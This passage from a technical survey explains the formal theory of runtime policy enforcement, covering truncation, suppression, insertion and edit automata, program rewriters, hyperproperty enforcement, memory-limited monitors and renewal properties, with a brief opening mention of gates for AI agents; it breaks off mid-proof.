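Ray reaches a similar result for AI agents. In Ray's model, a gate can block an action without stopping the agent, or substitute another action. Even so, gates enforce exactly the safety properties for which a gate can decide whether a violation has already occurred. (Ray leaves aside the property that no execution satisfies.) The result assumes that the gate correctly evaluates the policy's terms, such as whether an email contains personal information.

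The theorem also assumes that the target may attempt any sequence of actions. If something else restricts the target, a truncation automaton can enforce more policies. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring a program to have closed all its resources when it exits. This is not a safety property, because the execution `open` is invalid but its extension `open; close` is valid. But if a tool has already rewritten the program to close its resources at every exit, the automaton can allow `open` because `close` will follow.

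When the target is about to produce an invalid prefix, the automaton must either halt or wait. It may halt if none of the target's possible executions would repair the prefix, and it may wait if all of them would. If only some would, neither choice is safe, and no truncation automaton can precisely enforce the policy.

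## Limits set by computation, memory and seeing one execution at a time

In 2000, Mahesh Viswanathan added to Schneider's theory the condition that an algorithm can decide which finite executions are valid. Without this condition, some policies that no real monitor can enforce would count as enforceable.

One such policy requires a program to halt on every input. Hamlen and colleagues assume that the monitor can read the program's text, as an operating system can, so in their model the first action of every execution encodes the program. Whether an execution is valid can then depend on the program that produced it. If we call an execution valid when its program halts on every input, all executions of a program and all their nonempty prefixes get the same verdict. This test meets Schneider's conditions, even though halting is a liveness property. A monitor that could evaluate it would stop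 every offending program at its first action, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

### Which programs a monitor can reject

When the monitor can read the program, a policy divides programs into those that comply and those that don't. Viswanathan proved that the policies meeting Schneider's conditions and the new one are exactly the *co-recursively enumerable* (coRE) properties of programs. A property is coRE if some procedure rejects every violating program after finitely many steps and runs forever on every compliant one. Hamlen and colleagues proved the same result for their own model, in which programs are Turing machines that write their observable actions on a separate tape.

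For one direction, suppose we have a decidable test P that meets Schneider's conditions. The procedure simulates the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, applies P to each finite execution it finds, and stops at the first invalid one. If the program violates the policy, one of its executions has an invalid finite prefix, which the search eventually reaches. If the program complies, prefix closure means that its executions have no invalid prefixes, so the search never ends.

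For the other direction, suppose we have a procedure R that rejects exactly the violating programs. We call an execution of n actions valid if R has not rejected its program within n steps, which we can decide by running R for n steps. An invalid execution stays invalid as it grows, because R has already rejected the program. A program's executions become invalid after finitely many actions exactly when the program violates the policy.

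The proof is correct, but the test it constructs does not depend on when the program misbehaves. If a program makes a forbidden write at its third step and R takes a million steps to detect it, the monitor rejects the program long after the write has happened.

*Static analysis*, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. One such property is "the program terminates within 100 steps." A program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the analysis can simulate it on every input of that length. No static analysis can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever write to a disk's boot sector, but a monitor can enforce a ban on such writes by intervening when the program is about to make one.

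Every decidable property is also coRE, since a monitor could do the whole static analysis when the program loads. Static analysis still has practical advantages because it doesn't slow the program down and it finds the problem before there is a half-finished computation to undo.

### Rewriting the program

A *program rewriter* changes a program before it runs. Tools such as SASI, which insert a monitor into the target, are rewriters, but a rewriter may also make changes that no monitor could. Hamlen and colleagues define a rewriter for a policy as a computable function R that turns any program M into a program R(M), subject to two conditions:

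1. R(M) always satisfies the policy.
2. If M satisfies the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.

These conditions resemble soundness and transparency, but the second condition protects only programs that comply on every input. If even one execution of M is invalid, the rewriter may replace the whole program with one that prints an error message and stops. A transparent monitor must preserve that program's valid executions.

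Two programs are equivalent if they produce equivalent executions on every input, under whatever relation suits the system. Rewriting is useful only if no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose an algorithm could, and suppose the policy is a test on single executions that treats equivalent executions alike. We could then check whether M complies by computing R(M) and comparing the two programs. If they are not equivalent, M violates the policy by the second condition. If they are equivalent, M complies because R(M) does. Static analysis could therefore enforce the policy without rewriting. In practice, equivalence usually means that the programs behave alike on every input, and no algorithm can decide whether they do.

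This undecidability gives rewriters their extra power. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and untrusted programs can request a listing of the directory. The *secret-file policy* requires a program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy exactly, because it isn't coRE. Checking it means comparing a program's behavior with and without the file, which is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent.

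But a rewriter can change every request for the listing so that it returns a listing without the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it no longer can. Because the same change is right for both kinds of program, the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind it was given.

Even so, there are policies that no rewriter can enforce. One is that a program must halt on at least one input, where two programs count as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Suppose R is a rewriter for this policy. Given any program M, we can build a program M′ that takes a number i and a string s, runs M on s for i steps, and halts if M has halted by then but otherwise loops forever. M′ halts on some input if and only if M does.

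By the first condition, R(M′) halts on some input, and we can find such an input (j, t) by simulating R(M′) on all inputs in parallel. We then run M on t for j steps. If M halts within j steps, it satisfies the policy. If M does not halt within j steps, M′ loops on (j, t) while R(M′) halts on it, so the two are not equivalent. By the second condition, M′ then violates the policy, and so does M. This procedure decides whether M halts on at least one input, which is impossible, so R cannot exist.

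A policy can be harder to decide than this one and still be easy for a rewriter to enforce. One example is the policy that a program must halt on exactly the same inputs as a particular universal machine, which can simulate every other program. The rewriter enforces it by replacing every program with that machine. The policy has no practical use, but Hamlen and colleagues used it to prove that the rewriter-enforceable policies do not match any level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems.

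### Detecting a violation in time

Some coRE policies have no rewriter that enforces them, even though a rewriter can insert a monitor and so should be able to enforce every policy that monitors can. Hamlen and colleagues concluded that monitors cannot enforce those policies either, and that coRE is too large a class to describe what monitors can enforce. A monitor may fail because the policy forbids every response it has, as "never terminate" does for a monitor that can only halt the program, or because it detects the violation too late.

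Their example is a service that lends a resource to untrusted programs but can neither take it back from a program that has it nor halt that program. A program performs the action *use* whenever it uses the resource and *release* to declare that it has finished. The service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after releasing it.

We can test for this in two ways:

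- The early test rejects an execution at the release if the program could still use the resource afterwards, on any input.
- The late test rejects an execution when a use actually follows a release.

Suppose a program releases the resource, reads one bit of input, and uses the resource again if the bit is 1. On input 1, both tests reject the execution. On input 0, the early test rejects the execution at the release, while the late test accepts it. Both tests still classify the program as a violator because each rejects at least one execution. The two tests classify every program the same way, so they define the same policy.

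The two tests are not equally useful, however. A monitor with the early test could suppress the release, so the service would never lend the resource to a second program. But the early test is undecidable, because a program might release the resource, do an arbitrarily long computation, and use the resource only if the computation finishes. The late test is easy to compute, but by the time it detects a violation, two programs may already be using the resource. The definition of coRE doesn't distinguish between the tests because it depends only on which programs comply. The theorem about truncation automata avoids the problem by fixing in advance which executions are valid.

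Hamlen and colleagues call a test P *benevolent* if there is an algorithm D that accepts or rejects every finite execution such that

- if a program violates the policy, D rejects every finite prefix of its executions that P rejects; and
- if a program complies, D accepts every finite prefix of its executions.

For a violating program, D may also reject prefixes that P accepts. It can signal a violation early or even stop some harmless executions, but it may never interfere with a compliant program. The late test is benevolent, because D can scan the execution for a use after a release. The early test is not benevolent, because that would require D to decide at the release whether the computation that follows will finish.

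Their corrected class consists of the policies that are both coRE and enforceable by a rewriter. To justify it, they consider the kind of equivalence that inlined monitors need, where an algorithm can check whether two finite executions are equivalent, and equivalent executions have equivalent prefixes. They prove that for any policy in this class, every prefix-closed test that defines the policy and respects the equivalence is benevolent.

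The proof builds D from two searches that run in parallel on a finite execution σ of a program M. The first accepts σ if it finds an equivalent prefix in the execution of R(M) on the same input. The second runs the procedure that rejects violating programs, and rejects σ if that procedure rejects M. The second search eventually succeeds if M violates the policy, and the first does if M complies, because M and R(M) are then equivalent, so one of them always finishes. D never accepts an invalid σ, because every execution of R(M) is valid, and so is anything equivalent to a prefix of one.

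The following table places the examples in the corrected scheme.

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never write to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behave as if the secret file were absent | No | No | Yes |
| Never do anything the mechanism could do in response | No | No | No |
| Halt on at least one input | No | No | No |
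| The policy that no program satisfies | Yes | No | No |

Static analysis enforces the last policy by rejecting every program. A rewriter can't, because it has to return some program, and none complies.

The conditions on a rewriter apply to the program and the inserted monitor together, so a policy can also restrict what the monitor does. In the resource example, if the monitor cannot stop a use, we can treat suppressing a use as an action and forbid it. A rewriter that relied on suppressing uses would then violate the policy.

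### Policies that compare executions

The secret-file policy is one of many that restrict the flow of information. The best known is *noninterference*, which requires that a program's public outputs not depend on its secret inputs. Noninterference is not a property, because it cannot be checked on each execution separately. Among programs that read one secret bit and print one public bit, one that always prints 0 complies, and so does one that always prints 1. If noninterference were a test on single executions, every execution of these two programs would have to pass, including "read 0, print 0" and "read 1, print 1". But those are the only two executions of a program that prints the secret bit, so that program would also pass, even though it violates noninterference.

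In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a condition on a whole set of executions, which is what Schneider had called a policy. They also extended safety to these policies, calling a policy *hypersafety* if every violating program has some finite set of finite executions that no compliant program could have. If k executions are always enough to show a violation, the policy is *k-safety*. An ordinary safety property needs only one execution. Noninterference is 2-safety, because two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs prove a leak. If a secret is split into k shares, the policy that a program must never reveal all of them across its runs is k-safety.

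A monitor might try to enforce noninterference by running a second copy of the program with different secrets and comparing the outputs. Hamlen and colleagues considered and rejected this approach for the secret-file policy. Two executions can be equivalent without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to pause one copy indefinitely while waiting for the other.

The idea does work if the program must answer every input in finite time. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) studies deterministic programs of this kind. The enforcement mechanism cannot read the program's code, but it can run extra copies on other inputs and replace outputs. It must also answer each input before receiving the next. Like a rewriter, it has to make every program comply and leave the outputs of compliant programs unchanged.

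They proved that such a mechanism can enforce only hypersafety policies. If a program violates the policy, the mechanism must change the program's output on some finite input. By then, the mechanism has observed only finitely many finite runs. It would treat any other program with the same runs the same way, so that program's output would change too. Since the mechanism never changes a compliant program's output, every program with those runs must violate the policy, which is what hypersafety requires.

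Conversely, the mechanism can enforce any hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies, provided an algorithm can decide whether a finite set of runs already rules out compliance. A policy can fail this condition even when each step of a run is easy to check. In one example from Ngo and colleagues, the outputs are expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and each output must be the result of simplifying the previous one by a single step. Some expressions eventually reach a form that can't be simplified further, so a program that outputs one of them will run out of valid outputs. No algorithm can always recognise such an expression in advance, and the mechanism can't enforce the policy. Ngo and colleagues suspected that their condition is also necessary, but couldn't prove it.

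To enforce a policy, the mechanism has to choose which other inputs to try, since there may be infinitely many. For noninterference, one extra run is enough, using the public inputs without the secret ones. If two runs with the same public inputs have different public outputs, at least one of them must differ from this reference run. The mechanism therefore corrects any public output that differs from the reference run's. The result is a version of *secure multi-execution*, an existing technique that runs a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy.

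The mechanism must also make its corrections consistent across inputs. Suppose a policy requires opposite input bits to produce opposite output bits, and the program always outputs 0. Given input 0, a naive mechanism checks the program's output on 1, finds that it is also 0, and outputs 1 instead. Given input 1, it checks the program's output on 0 and again outputs 1 instead. The corrected program always outputs 1, which still violates the policy.

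Ngo and colleagues solve this by ordering the inputs and comparing each run only with the *corrected* outputs for earlier inputs. In this example, the mechanism leaves the output for input 0 unchanged. For input 1, it looks up its corrected output for input 0, which is 0, and outputs 1. The general construction is far too slow to use because it may compare a run with the runs on all earlier inputs. An efficient version needs a small set of inputs to try for each policy, and they did not find one for the policy on secret shares. Running extra copies also requires a program that can run again without its trial outputs taking effect.

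Halting a program to prevent a leak can itself leak information. If a monitor halts the program only when the secret bit is 1, anyone who notices the halt learns the bit. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, therefore designed enforcers that keep the system running and replace its outputs. Their policies are written in HyperLTL, a logic for relating several executions over time, and begin with "for all executions". Such an enforcer cannot enforce a policy that requires some execution with a certain feature to exist, because that execution could always come in a later session.

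Their results depend on how the executions arrive. In the parallel setting, a fixed number of sessions run at the same time, as when a trusted intermediary handles several contract signings. The enforcer treats the sessions as one large system and solves a game in advance against an opponent who chooses the inputs. It steps in just before any output that would leave it unable to guarantee the policy for every possible input, and chooses all outputs from then on.

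In the sequential setting, sessions come one after another without a known limit, as when a fitness tracker uploads a new stream of data each day. The enforcer can't change earlier sessions, but later ones must fit with them. Coenen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every policy of this form, whether it is enforceable in this setting. Their proof adds the requirement that outputs depend only on the current session's inputs. The enforcer then needs a fixed way of responding to inputs such that all the executions it could produce satisfy the policy together, and whether one exists was already known to be undecidable. Their practical alternative guarantees only that the enforcer can finish the current session correctly, so the next one may have no valid outputs.

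One test of the parallel version used Lamport's bakery protocol, which controls access to a shared resource. The policy required that swapping the roles of two processes also swap who gets access. For two executions, preparing the game took 313 seconds. Enforcing the policy on a pair of 10,000-step executions then took 0.15 seconds on average, even though the enforcer had to intervene in every pair. With more than two executions, the program had not finished constructing the game after two hours. In the worst case, preparation time grows triply exponentially with the number of executions, so comparing many executions this way is practical only for very simple policies.

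### Monitors with limited memory

Even when a policy concerns only one execution, the monitor needs to remember enough of that execution to enforce the policy. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it remembers which actions it has allowed, but not in what order or how often. A *shallow history automaton* is a security automaton whose state is a finite set H of actions. When it allows an action a, its new state is H ∪ {a}. The policy's author can choose only which actions the automaton allows in each state.

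This is enough to enforce "no Send after FileRead", since the automaton can reject Send whenever H contains FileRead. But it can't enforce a limit of three Sends, because H is the same after one Send as after three.

Fong used a policy with four actions to prove that these automata are strictly weaker than security automata. The only valid executions are a; b; c; d and b; a; d; c, and their prefixes. After a; b, the automaton must allow c, and after b; a, it must allow d. But H is {a, b} in both cases, so the automaton also allows a; b; d, which is invalid.

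A monitor can enforce many access-control policies without knowing the order of past events. Fong's main example is the *Chinese Wall policy*, which keeps consultants from advising a company when they have inside information about its competitor. Each file belongs to a company, and each company to a class of competitors. A consultant may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or if they have opened none from any company in the same class. For example, a consultant who has opened one bank's file can open that bank's other files or an oil company's, but not another bank's. The monitor only has to record which files each consultant has opened.

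Another example classifies programs by what they do. A browser may connect to the network and use temporary files, while an editor may use temporary files and read the user's files. A program that has used only temporary files could be either. Once it connects to the network, it counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. The automaton allows an action if some class permits that action and everything in H.

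Fong then generalised the idea to other ways of forgetting parts of the history, and arranged the resulting classes of policies by how much information they need. The classes range from policies that may need the full history to those that need no memory, such as "never write to the boot sector". Shallow history lies in between, as does *stack inspection*, which bases decisions on the chain of procedure calls in progress. Neither class contains the other. Fong considered only finite executions and put no limit on the monitor's computing power, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory.

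A shallow history can still grow with every new file a consultant opens. Talhi and co-authors later studied *bounded-history automata*, which can remember only a limited number of actions. Ngo and colleagues report that Talhi's group also gave an algorithm that decides whether such an automaton exists for a policy that is a locally testable language. Whether a sequence belongs to such a language depends only on how it begins and ends and on which short blocks of consecutive actions it contains.

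Memory limits are a bigger problem for monitors that hold actions back, because they must store each action until they can release it. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, 2022) examines what such a monitor should do when its buffer is full. Dropping the oldest or newest action is simple, but the remaining actions might no longer lead to a valid execution.

Their policies are finite automata that read finite executions, and an execution is valid if the automaton ends in an accepting state. When the buffer overflows, the monitor looks for a block of actions that takes the automaton from some state back to the same state. Removing such a block does not change which continuations are valid. The monitor removes the shortest one, or the oldest if there is a tie. If the buffer can hold at least as many actions as the automaton has states, such a block always exists,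 because a sequence that long must visit some state twice.

For example, suppose a valid execution consists of one or more letters followed by one or more digits, and the buffer holds four actions. The target attempts a; a; a; a; a; 1. The monitor stores the first four letters, since no execution without a digit is valid. The fifth letter does not fit, but it leaves the automaton in the same state as the fourth, so the monitor drops one letter. When the digit arrives, the monitor releases a; a; a; a; 1.

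This output is valid, but it differs from an input that was also valid, so the monitor is sound but not transparent up to equality. Shankar and colleagues have the monitor report a permanent change from "nominal" to "degraded" mode as soon as it drops anything. They treat the shortened execution as equivalent to the original because the same continuations are valid after both. This standard is weak for many actions. If the five letters were payments, the policy's automaton might treat four payments as equivalent to five, even though the recipient would be one payment short.

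The method suits actions that add nothing when repeated. In one of their examples, a self-driving car hands over control only after sensors confirm that the driver has a hand on the wheel, a foot on the brake and their eyes on the road. They assume that each condition stays satisfied once reported, so a second report that the hand is on the wheel is safe to discard.

The extra work is small in absolute terms. On a sequence of 10,000 actions that made the buffer overflow at almost every step, the bounded monitor took 0.057 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds for one with an unlimited buffer. Neither time includes the receiver's wait for buffered actions. Shankar and colleagues assume that the sender can continue despite this delay, so their method does not suit interactive programs.

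## Suppressing and inserting actions in finite executions

To hold an action back and release it later, a monitor must be able to suppress an action that the target attempts and insert an action of its own. Suppression alone lets a monitor drop a forbidden message without stopping the program, and insertion alone lets it close a file that the program has left open. In 2002 Bauer and colleagues defined one kind of automaton for each ability and a third kind with both, to find out which additional policies each kind could enforce.

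Ligatti and colleagues at first considered only finite executions. They argued in 2003 that web servers and operating systems always stop eventually, although people often describe them as running forever. If all executions are finite, the policy "the target terminates" is trivial, since every execution satisfies it.

### Four kinds of automaton

At each step, the automaton looks at the next action a that the target attempts and applies one of four rules.

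| Rule | Output | What happens to a | Automata with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | a | The automaton moves on to the next action | All four |
| Suppress | Nothing | The automaton moves on to the next action | Suppression, edit |
| Insert | A finite sequence τ | a is still the next action | Insertion, edit |
| Halt | Nothing | The automaton discards a and everything after it | All four |

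A truncation automaton has only the first and last rules. A *suppression automaton* can also suppress, an *insertion automaton* can also insert, and an *edit automaton* can do both.

Up to three functions determine which rule applies in state q:

- δ(q, a) gives the next state if the automaton accepts or suppresses a;
- ω(q, a) is + if it accepts a and − if it suppresses a;
- γ(q, a) gives the sequence τ to insert and the next state.

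For any state and action, at most one of δ and γ is defined. If neither is, the automaton halts the target. After an insertion, the automaton reads the same action again in its new state. For example, if a program tries to exit with a file open, an insertion automaton can insert a close action and then accept the exit.

In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues reduced the edit automaton to two rules, with a single function δ. If δ(q, a) = (q′, a′), the automaton outputs a′, moves to q′ and keeps a as the next action. If δ(q, a) = (q′, ·), it suppresses a and moves to q′. These two rules can imitate the others:

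- To accept a, the automaton inserts a copy of a and then suppresses the original.
- To insert a longer sequence, it inserts the actions one by one.
- To halt the target, it moves to a state in which it suppresses every further action.

A practical monitor would do each of these in one step, but proofs are easier with fewer rules. A target "halted" in this way may still be running, but its actions no longer have any effect. This counts as halting because the theory compares only outputs.

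### Why the extra abilities don't help without delay

Under precise enforcement, a monitor must output each action of a valid execution before it reads the next one. If the target may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton precisely enforce the same properties, namely the decidable safety properties that allow the empty execution.

The earlier proof that only safety properties can be precisely enforced applies to any monitor, because the target may stop at any point. If a monitor changes an invalid execution in case the target stops there, its output cannot match any continuation of that execution, so no continuation can be valid. Accepting and halting are enough to enforce safety properties, and all four kinds of automaton can do both.

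Suppose the only valid executions of a sale are · (the empty execution) and pay; serve. Neither suppression nor insertion lets a monitor output each action of a valid sale as the target attempts it. A monitor that suppresses pay can't output it before reading serve. A monitor that inserts serve as soon as the target attempts pay always produces a valid sale, but its output is one action ahead of the target.

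The extra abilities do change how a monitor handles executions that break the policy, since a suppression automaton can drop a forbidden Send without ending the program. Likewise, a shield can choose a better response to a violation, but it still can't enforce properties beyond safety.

### Unnecessary actions and repeatable ones

Effective enforcement is more permissive because the monitor may replace a valid execution with an equivalent one. In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues used this freedom to show that suppression and insertion enforce different sets of policies.

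The example for suppression is a system with an unauthenticated login, `ulogin`, and an authenticated one, `alogin`. The policy requires users who log in to use the authenticated login. The execution `ulogin` alone is invalid, but `ulogin; alogin` is valid and equivalent to `alogin`, since the first login adds nothing. Two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one.

A suppression automaton enforces this policy by dropping every ulogin. The output is equivalent to the input if alogin follows, and otherwise it contains nothing improper.

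An insertion automaton can't enforce the policy. If it accepts the ulogin and the user does nothing more, the output ends with an unauthenticated login and violates the policy. It must therefore halt the target, perhaps after inserting something. But the user might have gone on to attempt alogin once or twice. Those two executions are both valid but not equivalent to each other, so no single output can be equivalent to both. A truncation automaton fails for the same reason.

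The example for insertion is a ticket policy for San Francisco cable cars. A passenger who boards must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. The passenger may show the ticket twice but may not board twice. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton inserts "show the ticket to the driver" just before the boarding. If the passenger shows the ticket later, the second showing is redundant, so the output is equivalent to the input.

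A suppression automaton can't enforce a policy that lets passengers board a cable car before showing a ticket but still requires them to show one. It can't accept the boarding, because the passenger might never show a ticket. If it suppresses the boarding and the passenger then shows a ticket, it can't put the boarding back, and showing a ticket without boarding is not equivalent to riding the cable car.

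Suppression and insertion can each effectively enforce some policies that the other cannot. Suppression helps when an action may turn out to be improper and would be unnecessary even if it were proper. Insertion helps when the policy requires an action that does no harm if it happens twice. Ligatti and colleagues also proved exact conditions for each kind of automaton, but these mostly restate how the automaton works. For suppression, there must be a computable function that passes or drops each action in turn, making invalid executions valid and turning valid ones into equivalent ones, and finding that function amounts to designing the monitor.

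Both examples depend on the equivalence relation. If we require equality instead, suppression alone enforces no policies that truncation can't. A suppression automaton can't restore an action it has dropped, so to output a valid execution unchanged, it must accept each action as it comes, which is precise enforcement.

Insertion alone still adds a little enforcement power. For the single sale, an insertion automaton can respond to pay by inserting pay; serve and halting the target. If the seller was going to provide the service, the output equals the input. If not, the monitor has provided the service itself, assuming it can. This works only because pay has a single valid continuation. If the seller could also refund the customer, so that pay; refund was valid too, the automaton would have to guess which the seller was about to do.

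An edit automaton suppresses pay and waits for the next action, so it doesn't have to predict which of the two will come. It then inserts pay together with the action that arrived. Ligatti and colleagues made the same point with a market where payment and goods may come in either order.

### Holding actions back until the execution is valid

The same method works for every policy that an algorithm can check. The automaton keeps a record of σ, everything the target has attempted so far, and τ, the part of σ that it is holding back. When the target attempts an action a, there are two cases:

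- If σ; a is invalid, the automaton suppresses a and adds it to the end of τ.
- If σ; a is valid, the automaton inserts τ; a, suppresses the original a, and empties τ.

The earlier lamp policy requires a target to switch a lamp on and off in turn and leave it off. Suppose the target attempts on; off; on and then stops.

| Target attempts | Attempted so far | Held back | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
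| on | Invalid | on | · |
| off | Valid | Nothing | on; off |
| on | Invalid | on | on; off |

The final on never takes effect, so the lamp stays off.

The method always works because the output is at every point the longest valid prefix of what the target has attempted. This holds at the start because the empty execution is valid. It continues to hold in the first case, where the longest valid prefix doesn't change, and in the second, where it becomes the whole of σ; a. The output is therefore always valid, so the automaton is sound. If the target's complete execution is valid, its longest valid prefix is the execution itself, so the automaton outputs it unchanged.

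Ligatti (2006), in *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, calls a property *reasonable* if it allows the empty execution and an algorithm can decide which finite executions are valid. On finite executions, edit automata can effectively enforce every reasonable property, even when the output must equal the input for every valid execution.

Both conditions are also necessary for equality, for the same reasons as with truncation automata. The only condition that no longer applies is that the property must be a safety property.

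This is the broadest result in the theory, but it depends heavily on a definition of enforcement that ignores time. If the target issues `on` and then `off` an hour later, the edit automaton holds back `on` for the hour and then outputs `on; off` in immediate succession, so the lamp is lit only for an instant. This still counts as perfect enforcement because the output sequence equals the input sequence.

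The same difficulty arises with the strict version of the ten-step rule, which requires a target that acquires a resource to release it within ten actions. The automaton suppresses acquire until release arrives, then outputs the whole sequence, so a program that needs the resource between the two actions can't use it.

In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues describe the monitor as *feigning* acceptance. Each action appears to the target program to have succeeded, although none has taken effect yet. They compare this to the intentions file that a database keeps during a transaction. The database records the changes a program requests, makes them visible together if the transaction completes, and otherwise discards them. This suits a database because nobody outside the transaction should see the changes before it completes. For a file or a network connection, the monitor would have to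 give the program a convincing imitation of that file or connection.

### When some executions cannot happen

A monitor can also enforce some properties beyond safety without delaying actions. The proof for precise enforcement assumes that the target can stop after any sequence of actions, but a type checker, program analysis or rewriting tool may have ruled out some executions before the target runs. The Java virtual machine, for instance, checks types before running a program and permissions while the program runs. Ligatti and colleagues call a system *uniform* if the target can produce every finite sequence of actions, and *nonuniform* if some sequences can't occur as complete executions.

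In a nonuniform system, the monitor needs to be correct only on the executions that can occur. If σ is invalid but the target can't stop after σ, the monitor may accept all of σ and wait for the rest of the execution.

Ligatti and colleagues use a system with three possible executions, in which a program acquires a resource, uses it zero, one or two times, and releases it:

- acquire; release
- acquire; use; release
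- acquire; use; use; release

Suppose the operator has published a limit of two uses and then discovers that the system can't handle the load. The operator now wants to allow only one use but can't change the published limit. A suppression automaton can precisely enforce the new limit by dropping the second use and accepting the release that follows. An insertion automaton can also enforce it, by inserting release when the program attempts the second use and then halting the program. A truncation automaton can't, because halting the program at the second use leaves the resource unreleased.

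Now suppose the policy instead requires at least one use. An insertion automaton accepts the program's actions and, if the program hasn't used the resource, inserts a use before the release. A suppression automaton can't insert the missing use, and it can't suppress the acquire either, because the program might still go on to comply.

For precise enforcement in nonuniform systems, insertion is strictly more powerful than suppression. When a suppression automaton that precisely enforces a policy first drops an action, the target's execution can no longer become valid, because the automaton never drops an action from a valid execution. An insertion automaton can accept every action before that one, search for a finite sequence that would make the output valid, insert it and halt the target. Such a sequence exists because the suppression automaton must also produce a valid output that begins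 with the same accepted actions.

The same argument applies to the first change that an edit automaton makes, so edit automata precisely enforce only what insertion automata can. Bauer and colleagues pointed out that suppression remains useful in practice. Finding a suitable ending to insert may take too long, and the ending may be very different from what the program was meant to do. A suppression automaton can instead drop one action and let the program continue.

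The exact condition for insertion and edit automata concerns every invalid sequence σ with which some possible execution begins. One of two things must be true:

1. no possible execution that begins with σ is valid; or
2. the target can't stop after σ, and the monitor can compute a sequence γ(σ) such that σ; γ(σ) is valid.

In the first case, the monitor can intervene without disrupting a valid execution. In the second, it can safely accept σ because it will be able to act again before the execution ends and has a repair available. In a uniform system the target can stop anywhere, so the second case never arises and the condition reduces to safety.

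### Closing files at the end of a run

Suppose a program can open, read and close a file, and must not leave the file open when it finishes. This requirement is not a safety property, so in a uniform system no monitor can precisely enforce it. An edit automaton can effectively enforce it by holding back the open action until the program tries to close the file, but then the program has no open file to read.

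Now suppose that every execution finishes with a special action *end*, which occurs nowhere else. Bauer and colleagues suggested that a tool could arrange this by inserting the action wherever a program exits. An insertion automaton can then accept open and read immediately, and keep track of whether the file is open. When the program attempts end, the monitor inserts close if necessary and accepts the end:

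- open; read; end becomes open; read; close; end.
- open; read; close; end comes out unchanged.

The program gets its data without delay, and the monitor precisely enforces the policy. In terms of the exact condition, the program can't stop after `open; read`, and the repair is `close; end`.

The end action makes the strict ten-step rule enforceable too. The monitor accepts the acquire, and inserts a release if the program is about to use up its ten actions or end without releasing. A suppression automaton can't enforce the rule even with the end action. It could block everything except a release once the program reaches the limit, but the program might end without attempting one.

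A program can also acquire a resource and then loop forever without performing another action the monitor can observe. For this case, Bauer and colleagues proposed a timeout signal that the monitor treats like the end action.

They concluded in 2002 that monitors which suppress and insert actions need help from program analysis or rewriting to enforce policies beyond safety. At the time they had defined only precise and conservative enforcement. A year later they defined effective enforcement, which lets a monitor delay actions instead of relying on analysis or rewriting.

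Such help can amount to doing the monitor's job. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a truncation automaton can precisely enforce more than safety properties only when the system already rules out many of the invalid executions that the automaton could not have handled. For example, if a rewriting tool has put a close at every exit, a monitor that accepts every action precisely enforces the file policy. The tool does all the enforcing, and any mistake in the tool leads directly to a violation.

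A tool that only adds the end action leaves more of the work to the monitor. The tool needs no information about files, and the same action works for any policy about what a program must finish before it exits. But the tool must still find every exit. If it misses one, the program can exit there with the file open, and the monitor gets no signal to close it.

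## Infinite executions and renewal properties

An edit automaton that holds actions back until the execution is valid can effectively enforce every reasonable property, but the proof assumes that every execution ends. Ligatti and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2005, partly because it is false for many real systems. The assumption also made it impossible to compare the properties that edit automata enforce with safety and liveness properties, whose definitions cover infinite executions.

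For example, the automaton can't enforce the policy "the target terminates". Every finite execution satisfies this policy, so the automaton outputs each action immediately. If the target runs forever, the output is also infinite and violates the policy. The automaton can't prevent this by intervening after some number of actions, because the target might have been about to stop by itself. In that case the execution would have been valid, and transparency requires the automaton to output all of it.

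### The definition

A property P is an *infinite renewal property*, or *renewal property* for short, if an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid:

∀ infinite σ : P(σ) ⇔ {finite σ′ ≼ σ : P(σ′)} is an infinite set

Under a renewal property, an infinite execution may switch between valid and invalid stages. It is valid if it always becomes valid again after an invalid stage, and invalid if it stays invalid from some point on.

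For example, suppose a target that does anything must eventually perform an audit. If an infinite execution contains an audit, every prefix that includes the audit is valid. If it contains none, its only valid prefix is the empty execution. This policy is therefore a renewal property.

The definition does not restrict which finite executions are valid, so if all executions are finite, every property is a renewal property. This is why the earlier result needed no such condition. The valid finite executions determine which infinite executions are valid, so each set of finite executions corresponds to exactly one renewal property. The only renewal property that allows every finite execution is the trivial one, which also allows every infinite execution. "The target terminates" allows every finite execution but no infinite ones, so it is not a renewal property.

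Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite execution satisfies a safety property, all its prefixes are valid, and there are infinitely many of them. Conversely, suppose that infinitely many prefixes of an infinite execution are valid. Every other prefix is the beginning of a longer valid one, so it is valid too. An infinite execution whose finite prefixes are all valid satisfies the safety property.

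### Why edit automata can enforce them

Ligatti and colleagues proved the following theorem, which also appears in the longer version of their paper from 2009:

*For every reasonable renewal property, there is an edit automaton that effectively enforces it up to equality.*

The automaton is the same as for finite executions. Its output is always the longest valid prefix of the input so far, which we already know is enough for finite inputs.

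For an infinite input σ, there are two cases:

- *Infinitely many prefixes of σ are valid.* The automaton releases everything it holds each time it reaches one of them, so every action of σ eventually comes out and the output is σ. Because P is a renewal property, σ is valid, as soundness requires.
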